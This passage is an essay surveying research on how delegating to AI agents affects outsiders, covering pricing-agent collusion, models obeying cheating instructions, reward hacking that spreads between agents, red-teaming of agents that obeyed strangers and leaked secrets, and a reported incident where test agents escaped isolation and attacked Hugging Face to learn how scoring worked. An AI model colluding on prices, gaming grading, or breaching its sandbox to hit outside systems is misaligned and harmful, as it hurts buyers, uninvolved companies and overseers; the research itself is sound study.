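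Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one party that makes offers to many others, where each person's payoff depends on everyone's deals. To get a signature, the party making the offers must leave each person at least as well off as she would be if she alone refused. With public offers, its profit is therefore

total gain of all the parties − sum of what each would get by refusing alone.

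If other people's deals don't affect someone who refuses, what that person gets by refusing is fixed, and the most profitable set of deals for the party making the offers is also the best for the parties as a group. If the deals hurt those who refuse, more deals make refusing less attractive, so the party making the offers can pay each of the others less to accept. Segal proves that, under some conditions on how the gains add up, the parties then tend to make more deals than would maximize their own total gain.

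One of his applications is exclusive contracts. Suppose a mill earns $50 a week from each of three bakeries. A cheaper mill would open if at least two of the bakeries were free to buy from it, and each free bakery would then save $80 a week. The old mill offers each baker $1 a week to buy only from it. A baker who expects the other two to sign knows that the cheaper mill won't open whatever she does, so she takes the dollar. If all three reason this way, the old mill keeps its $150 a week and the bakers miss out on $240 in savings. As a group, the four are $90 a week worse off, even though they all agreed to the contracts and nobody lied.

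The bakers could also all refuse, since each does best by refusing if she expects the others to refuse. Segal focuses on the outcome that suits the party making the offers. The three bakers are more likely to avoid that outcome if they talk to each other first, but an agent could make its offers and collect their signatures before they have talked.

Segal's "efficiency" counts only the parties to the bargaining, and he says in a footnote that it has no normative appeal where deals affect people who take no part, such as final consumers. In another of his examples, a firm tries to buy up its competitors and create a monopoly. Each competitor would like the others to sell, because it could then stay in business and charge the higher price. So they may hold out, and the monopoly may fail to form even where it would have raised the industry's profits. This bargaining failure leaves customers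 better off, so agents that bargained well enough to avoid it would harm them.

Secrecy can also help customers. Suppose a supplier with no costs sells to two competing shops, and the shop price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. The three firms together earn the most by selling 50 units, say 25 through each shop. If the supplier deals with each shop privately, it can sell 25 units to the first and then agree to sell 37.5 units to the second. This earns the supplier and the second shop more, and the first shop less. The shop price falls from 50 to 37.5. A rule that made agents reveal all their deals to each other might prevent this, and customers would pay more.

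### Delegation games

Segal's parties act for themselves. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, analyse what happens when everyone leaves the decisions to an agent. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and an agent's payoffs may differ from its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues separate four ways for this to go badly:

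| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | It wants something different from what its principal wants | It wants the right thing but chooses badly |
| All the agents | Their goals conflict | They could all gain by working together but fail to |

They measure each on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that the measures are independent, so knowing three of them doesn't reveal the fourth.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers have the same preferences as their cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. Each car has made the best choice for its own passengers, but the average would have been 4 if one had taken the beach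 road.

The loss can be much larger. Say two agents get 98 each if both hold back and 2 each if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by pushing ahead, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly loyal and competent agents can lose almost everything their principals could have had.

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average can fall below the best possible:

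loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)] + R.

M grows with the misalignment between agents and their principals, and w* is the best average the agents could reach. The worst average they can settle at is w₀ if they play flawlessly but selfishly, and wₑ if they make mistakes. C is their collective capability, r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R allows for agents that give some principals too much weight. For the two cars, M and R are 0, r is 1, w* is 4, and both w₀ and wₑ are 3, so the loss is at most 1 − C. Cars that are half as good as possible at coordinating lose at most half a point on average. In randomly generated games, raising any of the four measures also raised the principals' average.

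All these averages leave out anyone who isn't a player. Suppose a woman who lives on the beach road loses 5 for every car that passes.

| Where the cars go | Both passengers | Resident | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the motorway | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One on each road | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Both on the beach road | 0 | −10 | −10 |

When the cars learn to coordinate, they move from the first row to the second. The passengers gain 2 and the resident loses 5. If she instead ran a café and gained 5 from each passing car, the same improvement would raise the total from 6 to 13. The theorem holds in both cases, but it does not limit how much she can lose.

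One could include her as a third player whose agent has only one option. The best outcome for the three is then for both cars to take the motorway, which they would have done without any coordination. But someone must first know about her and decide how much her loss counts.

### When delegation lowers prices

Delegation can also hurt the people who delegate and help outsiders. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows this for owners who hire managers, and the same reasoning applies to an owner who sets a selling agent's goal.

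Two mills sell the same flour, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 40 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to produce. If the owners decide for themselves and produce q₁ and q₂, the first owner earns (30 − q₁ − q₂)q₁. Her best quantity is (30 − q₂)/2, and the other owner's is (30 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each sells 10. The price is then 20, and each mill earns a profit of 10 on each of its 10 units, or 100. Buyers' surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay, is half the square of the total quantity, or 20²/2 = 200.

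Now each owner hires a manager and rewards him partly for profit and partly for sales revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so the manager acts as if flour were cheaper to produce than it is. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts of unit cost that the two reward schemes lead the managers to ignore. The first manager's best quantity rises to (30 + s₁ − q₂)/2, and the managers settle at

q₁ = (30 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3, with a true profit per unit of (30 − s₁ − s₂)/3.

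The first owner chooses s₁ to maximize the product of these two, which gives s₁ = (30 − s₂)/4. The other owner does the same, so both choose 6. In this example, that means putting 40% of the weight on profit and 60% on sales. Each mill now sells 12 units at a profit of 6 per unit and earns 72. The price falls to 16, and buyers' surplus rises to 24²/2 = 288.

| Who uses this reward scheme | Quantities | Profits | Buyers' surplus | Total |
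|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Only the first | 14 and 8 | 112 and 64 | 242 | 418 |
| Both | 12 and 12 | 72 and 72 | 288 | 432 |

Each owner earns more by using the scheme, whether or not the other owner does, because an aggressive manager makes the rival mill cut back. But when both use it, both earn less than if neither did. They would like to agree to stop. Each would then earn 28 more, and buyers would lose 88.

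The result depends on the other manager knowing about the scheme and believing that it will last. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change these contracts and that managers learn about each other's incentives over time. An owner can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in seconds without telling anyone, so a rival has less reason to believe they will last unless the owner publishes them and can't easily change them. The effect also shrinks as the number of firms grows.

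The mills' neighbours are third parties too. The mills now produce four more units between them. If the dust and noise of milling cost the neighbours more than $8 a unit, their extra losses exceed the combined gain of $32 to mills and buyers.

### When delegation raises prices

Suppose instead that the mills sell different kinds of flour and compete by setting prices. Each mill's sales equal 33 units minus twice its own profit per unit, plus the other mill's profit per unit. If the owners set their own prices, each makes a profit of 11 per unit, sells 22 units and earns 242.

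In this kind of market, Fershtman and Judd find that owners do the opposite and penalise their managers for sales, which makes the managers charge more. With these numbers, each mill sells 21 units at a profit of 12 each and earns 252. Together the two mills gain 20, while buyers lose 43.

In both markets, the owner uses her manager to change what the other mill does. When mills choose quantities, a commitment to produce more makes the rival produce less. When they choose prices, a commitment to charge more makes it safe for the rival to charge more too. Each owner seeks only her own profit, but buyers gain when mills choose quantities and lose when they choose prices.

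### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The owners in these models deliberately skew their managers' incentives, but AI agents can keep prices high even when their owners ask only for profit. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

Pricing programs learned to collude in simulations before language models were used to set prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* reports that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

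Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous round. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and never mentioned collusion, retaliation or who the competitor was. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated the importance of profit, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

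To find out why, they went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so worry about price wars seems to be part of the cause. They report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

The effect varies a lot between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the instructions that stressed profit, and in 29% with the other version. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices but did not fully solve the problem. Making the agents expect to pay damages, or adding another active seller, worked better.

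*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that collusion can weaken. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long-run objectives priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them had only a short-run objective, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. With three long-run agents it was 36%, but it dropped to 11% with four and 3% with five.

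*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the implication that buyers are safe with enough sellers or enough variety. Lee ran markets of four firms for 200 rounds, using inexpensive models from four developers in 11 mixes, with 20 runs of each mix. The agents couldn't communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% means firms earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

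| Models that the four firms used | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| One of each, including GPT | 2% | 1.41 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |

Four DeepSeek agents priced about 13% above the competitive level, while four Claude agents priced more than 40% above it. The DeepSeek result is close to what Keppo and colleagues found for four agents on a different DeepSeek model. So having several sellers protects buyers less if all the sellers use a model that sets high prices.

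Mixed markets overall weren't significantly less collusive than uniform ones, either. The market with one agent of each kind had low prices, but the mix of Gemini and Claude had the highest profits of all. Most differences between particular mixes and their uniform counterparts are too uncertain to rely on, because Lee made many comparisons with 20 runs each.

In the GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left and the firms earned less than they would have under competition. The agents' notes contained a rule to stay close to the others' prices, but no profit calculations. Buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged, yet a regulator looking for unusually high profits would have missed the harm.

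In the mixed markets, the firms that pushed prices up gained less than some of their rivals. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, but earned lower profits than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged slightly less and won more customers. This matters when deciding which firm to hold responsible, because the firm that profits most may have done little to raise the price.

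Agents can keep prices high more effectively when they can talk to each other or when someone tunes their instructions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel, in which models from every major developer formed cartels and set minimum prices without being told to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improved instructions made high prices more stable, and the behaviour carried over to new market settings. Buyers' own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which shopping platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents at the consumer's expense, without any agreement between them.

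All of these markets are simulated, with no shopkeeper to overrule the agent when customers complain. There is some evidence from real markets, but it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Does every principal's consent make delegation permissible?

People who defend an arrangement of agents may argue that no one has grounds to object, since every principal agreed to it. The bakery owner may run her business as she likes and delegate anything she may do herself, and the firms she deals with chose to take part.

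This is a good defence against complaints from the principals, as long as they knew what they were agreeing to. It is also a good defence against complaints from the rival, because the owner could have phoned the supplier and asked for the early slot without the rival's permission, and having an agent ask doesn't change that.

It fails for the employee because her private number didn't belong to the owner, the sourcing firm or the negotiating firm, so they had no right to give it away even though all three agreed.

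The claim therefore needs a condition. Delegation is permissible if every principal consents and the agents do nothing that would wrong an outsider if the principals did it themselves. This condition covers both the stored number and lies about the rival's finances.

Pricing agents can still meet the condition when buyers pay far too much. A shopkeeper could have set each price by hand, and no owner made an agreement with another. But the buyers' loss is harder to excuse than the rival's. We tolerate the rival's loss largely because competition is good for buyers, and here buyers lose because the firms have stopped competing. It's debatable whether this wrongs buyers or is only bad for them, but either way it's a reason to restrict such agents, even if every principal consents to their use.

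Large numbers of requests cause a similar problem, even when each request is fairly harmless. A baker who asks one supplier for a better slot will occasionally displace a neighbour. But if thousands of agents ask every supplier every night for slots that other customers hold without a contract, no informal arrangement is safe.

Requiring consent from everyone affected would be too strict, because the rival would refuse, and so would every business that stood to lose a customer. The principals' approval is also weak evidence of how outsiders fare. The two mills that choose quantities would agree to stop delegating, which would leave buyers 88 worse off, and the two that set prices would agree to continue, which would leave buyers 43 worse off.

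A more useful test may be whether outsiders could reasonably accept the practice as a general rule. The rival probably could accept agents that compete for delivery slots, because she can use one too and may win the next slot. Buyers have no such reason to accept agents that stop undercutting each other, and the employee gains little from a rule that lets strangers keep her number. People will disagree about what outsiders could accept, so the test doesn't replace asking the outsiders themselves where that is practical. For example, the negotiating agent was already writing to the supplier, so it could have asked for a work number.

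## Whether agents in chains and groups treat outsiders worse

The bakery owner probably wouldn't phone the flour supplier and lie about her rival, but she might tell an agent to get the early slot and never ask how it did. If people accept things done for them that they wouldn't do themselves, or if agents in a group overlook harms that one agent would notice, delegation leaves outsiders worse off even when the same rules apply to everyone. Economists tested this idea on people long before AI agents were available.

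### People who act through someone else

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which a person repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a passive recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. In such a setting, the person hiring doesn't have to ask agents to be selfish, because rehiring those who share little has the same effect.

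In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whom people blame for an unfair division when the choice can be delegated. Groups of four students divided 20 points. Either everyone got 5, or two players got 9 each and the other two, the recipients, got 1 each. One of the two players who could gain, the dictator, either chose the division or left the choice to the other, the delegate. One recipient could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

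When a delegate chose the unfair division, recipients punished mainly the delegate and punished the dictator very little. About 40% of delegates chose it. Before any punishment, a dictator who delegated could therefore expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points, compared with 5 for choosing the fair division himself. Each recipient could expect 3.4 points instead of 5. Dictators delegated three times as often when recipients could punish as when they couldn't, so avoiding blame was a strong motive. In a ten-round version, recipients did not learn to blame dictators more, and dictators delegated increasingly often.

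Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player's action raised the probability of the unfair result. Delegating raised it from 0 to roughly 40%, and the delegate's choice raised it from there to 100%. On this view, a principal who picks an agent that is certain to behave badly should get nearly all the blame. But *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that recipients punished dictators less for acting through an intermediary, even when he could choose only between two unfair divisions. A rival who discovers how she lost her delivery slot may similarly blame the negotiating firm, even if the owner's instructions left it little choice.

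Delegation among people can hurt recipients and protect the person at the top, but it doesn't always. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let people choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, perhaps because selfish people prefer to decide for themselves. In *Shifting blame* (Garofalo and Rott), when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more.

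### Asking a machine to cheat

Some machines can be given just a goal, which can make it easier for people to benefit from dishonesty without ordering it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people roll a die in private and earn one cent for each spot they report. Over ten rolls, an honest player earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six earns 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

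| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each of the six faces | About 75% |
| Through a machine, by picking one of three sets of example reports to train it on | About 50% |
| Through a machine, with a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who turned the dial never had to write "when you see a two, report a six". But honesty also fell when participants had to write out every rule, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, so being able to leave the cheating unstated explains much of the drop but not all. The 597 people in this study had no choice about delegating. In a second study, 801 people could choose, and the roughly half who delegated had nearly the same honesty rates as participants in the first.

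They then had 390 people write plain-language instructions for human agents and for AI models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. The larger difference was in how the agents responded. When the instructions asked for outright cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%.

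Cheating in the die game costs only the experimenters. Köbis and colleagues added a game in which participants declare earnings and pay a 35% tax that goes to the Red Cross, so a false declaration takes money from the charity. Models obeyed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat, although refusing cost them money. In the die game, the gap remained when humans received the instructions written for models and models received those written for humans.

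A human delegate can protect an outsider by refusing an instruction, and in a chain of delegates, each one can refuse. If three people each obeyed a dishonest instruction 40% of the time, independently of each other, the instruction would get through all three 6% of the time (0.4³). If three models each obeyed it 95% of the time, also independently, it would get through 86% of the time (0.95³). Nobody has tested such chains, and three copies of one model would probably not decide independently.

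Reminders helped, especially specific ones. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the principal's message forbidding the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did less. This makes outsiders harder to protect in a chain, because someone has to foresee the particular wrong, such as lying about a rival's finances, and each agent has to pass the prohibition on. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply with dishonest requests less often, though the oldest of the four was the easiest to correct.

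### A team of nine and the patients it missed

A group of agents can cause harm that nobody asked for. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

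Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget paid for treating only 14, so the agents had to choose between staying within budget and treating every patient with sepsis. The patients had no say in this choice. In the team, a manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. The coders couldn't message each other, and all nine agents ran on the same model.

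A second job was to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of them misinformation. The most popular articles were mostly false, so attracting readers conflicted with informing them.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | True articles among those recommended, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
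| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 point | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About −5 points | −12 to −17 points |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did. Yet the same model had the smallest gap on the news task. A company that tests a team on one task therefore learns little about how the team will treat outsiders on another. These gaps are probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen tasks, because Srinivasan and colleagues picked tasks on which earlier research had already found a gap.

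Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Social psychologists described this in the 1960s in witnesses to emergencies, who help less often when other people are present. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it endangered patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested the program less often and noticed the danger less often. When they did notice it, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

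Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. Adjusting for testing and noticing reduced the gap to 16.8 points, and also adjusting for attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 3.9. On these figures, about 30% of the gap came from teams not finding the danger, and another 54% from their not acting on it.

This suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't randomly assign teams to test or not, and the model that read the transcripts had access to the number of patients each program had missed, though it was instructed to count a behaviour only if it could quote evidence. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

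The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because here Srinivasan and colleagues did change who was responsible:

| Change to the team | Result in the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Group chat | Partial improvement with two of the models |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems | Did not reliably help |
| Every coder is personally responsible for safety | Did not reliably help |
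| Coders report safety concerns to the manager, who decides | Did not reliably help |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Modest, uneven improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any part of the program | Helped with most models |
| Safety lead and safety document together | Matched the single agent with every model |

Making one agent responsible mostly worked but making everyone responsible failed, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. The document seems to work differently, since it didn't make teams test or notice more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. The combination also did best in the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

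They also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with innocent requests and others asking for help with things like evading sanctions. A model graded how ethical the proposals were, and it gave teams running on Opus 4.1 lower scores than single agents. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agents'. The gaps were mostly smaller with the other models. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

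### When other users become outsiders

The nine agents in the sepsis team had a common goal, but in the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, each agent served a different user. The experiments compared this setup with a single agent that served all the users. With separate agents, each user is a principal of one agent and a third party to the others. If three bakers each have their own agent instead of sharing one, each agent works for one baker, and the other two are outsiders to it.

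Separate agents did worse for the group in all four settings, including the shared computing budget and the booked-up clinic. One reason was that many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Some agents also interfered with other users' jobs without asking, although agents on Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so a test that scores only the total would reward agents for interfering.

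Another setting involved groups ordering food or booking a trip together. One user asked for something specific, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule, and the test was whether the final order respected that request. The shared agent respected it about twice as often as separate agents did. In 94% to 99% of completed team orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

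Software can force an agent to wait for the last message before checking out, as a person in charge of one order might. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread. The request survived in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns with the rule and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent check out raised the figure to just 47%. A lead helped with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities, but not when the information arrived too late.

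The clinic test also shows agents being reluctant to harm an outsider. Fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked that patient on a later day and left the routine appointment alone. The test counts this as a failure because the urgent patient was seen too late.

### People who are not the owner

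A stranger can also write to an agent directly. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own email account and computer, and an owner who configured and controlled it. Anyone else who contacted the agent was a "non-owner".

The agents were often too obliging. They followed unauthorised instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and sometimes mistook an impostor for the owner. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In another case, agents passed on defamatory claims about someone.

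An agent that obeys a stranger can hurt other outsiders, even though obeying may look like good treatment. If the bakery's agent answers anyone who asks about the bakery's mailbox, it exposes the suppliers and employees who wrote to that mailbox. An agent treats outsiders well only if it can tell which of their requests it should honour. The rival has a fair claim to know that she is dealing with an agent, but not to learn what a mill charges the bakery.

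Some attacks failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their eleven main cases show that agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do. Unlike the sepsis study, theirs had no single-agent comparison, and people initiated most of the agents' actions.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents also learn from each other what is acceptable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

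Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of those in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, even in the first round, when the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and not from being in a team. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

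Seeing each other's work did affect whether agents cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, but other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model, so which models copy more may depend on the setting.

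Some agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheats they saw. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater could make cheating spread. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, though none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. Cheating also carried over to new tasks within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over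 with only written notes.

These experiments measured rule-breaking rather than harm to outsiders, since nobody outside the team lost anything. But outsiders often depend on such rules. If a hundred purchasing agents share a record and one of them gets an early slot by lying about another bakery, the rest could learn to lie from a note that the deal was "accepted".

### The Hugging Face break-in

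In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing harmed a real company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

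The agents were trying to get passing scores. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had not built the check they expected, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

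Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and had not agreed to any of it. The attack on its systems began on 11 July, and by that afternoon most of the agents active on the message board had joined. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day, for reasons METR doesn't know. METR investigated how the agents behaved and did not estimate what the break-in cost the company.

Diffusion of responsibility explains little of this. The agents cooperated closely, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could teach the others something. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which the recipients often delegated further. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. A team with a leader and clear assignments can still harm outsiders if nobody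 has the job of protecting them. The sepsis teams did better with a lead because that lead was responsible for the patients.

METR found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it fell outside their assigned tasks. Its evidence includes about 1,300 transcripts that contain the agents' reasoning. But investigators had only six days at OpenAI, left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from exceptions it marks.

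### Three ways to overlook an outsider

Suppose the bakery's agents take the rival's Monday slot and none of them allows for the effect on her. Diffused responsibility is one possible reason. The negotiating agent notices that someone will lose a delivery but assumes that the sourcing agent or the supplier will deal with it.

Another possible reason is that the harm is split into innocent parts, as when one agent asks which bakeries have contracts and another requests a slot. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that someone can deliberately combine two individually safe models to do a harmful task that neither does reliably alone.

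The third possibility is that one agent has all the facts and does as it is told. In 1938, the American telephone executive Chester Barnard used the term *zone of indifference* for the range of orders an employee carries out without question. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI agents. A model's safety training and standing instructions set the limits of its zone, and it complies with any request within them. In a long chain, a harm that depends on context can then pass from agent to agent because no single request looks bad enough to stop. Tomašev and colleagues suggest designing agents to pause when a request is technically permitted but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a person.

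These explanations call for different remedies. A safety lead helps if agents notice a harm but leave it to others to address. If no agent has all the relevant information, someone must first combine what each one has. An agent that has the facts but never considers them needs something to make it do so, such as a specific reminder.

The studies differ in how well they separate these explanations:

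| Study | What it changed | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Hamman and colleagues | Whether a person shares money directly or hires an agent | The overall effect of delegating, not its cause |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Whether a person can delegate, and whether recipients can punish | Avoiding blame |
| Köbis and colleagues, on principals | How people instruct a machine | How explicitly they must ask for cheating |
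| Köbis and colleagues, on agents | Whether a human or a model gets the instruction | Willingness to obey |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One agent or nine, and who is responsible for safety | Diffused responsibility, most clearly through the safety lead |
| Paliskara and colleagues | One agent for everyone or one for each user | Separate loyalties and separate information, mixed together |
| Vaid | What agents see of each other's work | Example and apparent permission |

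None of this evidence isolates the effect of the zone of indifference. The models in the die game obeyed dishonest instructions far more often than people did, which fits the idea, but they may have reflected and then decided to obey, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of split harms either. Each sepsis coder was assigned only one part of the program, but all of them could open and run the whole program, and most of the gap came from teams that had found the danger and not fixed it.

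### Longer chains and larger groups

Limiting the length of chains or the size of groups would protect outsiders best if each added step or agent made their treatment worse. To test whether this happens, researchers would need to give the same task to chains of different lengths, or to groups of different sizes, and change nothing else.

The closest research on the depth of delegation was done with people. Bartling and Fischbacher compared no delegation with one step while keeping the 20 points the same, but their delegates could not delegate further. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat team of eleven consulting agents with a team of twelve in which a partner delegated through four managers. The teams differed in size and in who talked to whom as well as in depth, so the comparison can't show what an extra step does by itself.

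Vaid varied team size on a fixed problem. When the shared record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did. Size alone had almost no effect, but these agents had no teammate's work to copy. When members can see each other's work, a larger team has more chances to produce a first cheat for others to copy. The decline in participation that Paliskara and colleagues found in larger teams is harder to interpret, because they used different scenarios for different team sizes.

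There is therefore good evidence that one agent and a team can treat outsiders differently, but hardly any that a chain of four agents treats them worse than a chain of two. Researchers could test this by giving the same bakery order to chains of one, two and four agents running on the same model, and counting how often each chain takes a slot that another customer is using or stores a private phone number. Every agent would need to see the owner's original message, because an instruction lost along the chain could otherwise look like indifference to the other customer.

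## Notice, refusal and redress for third parties

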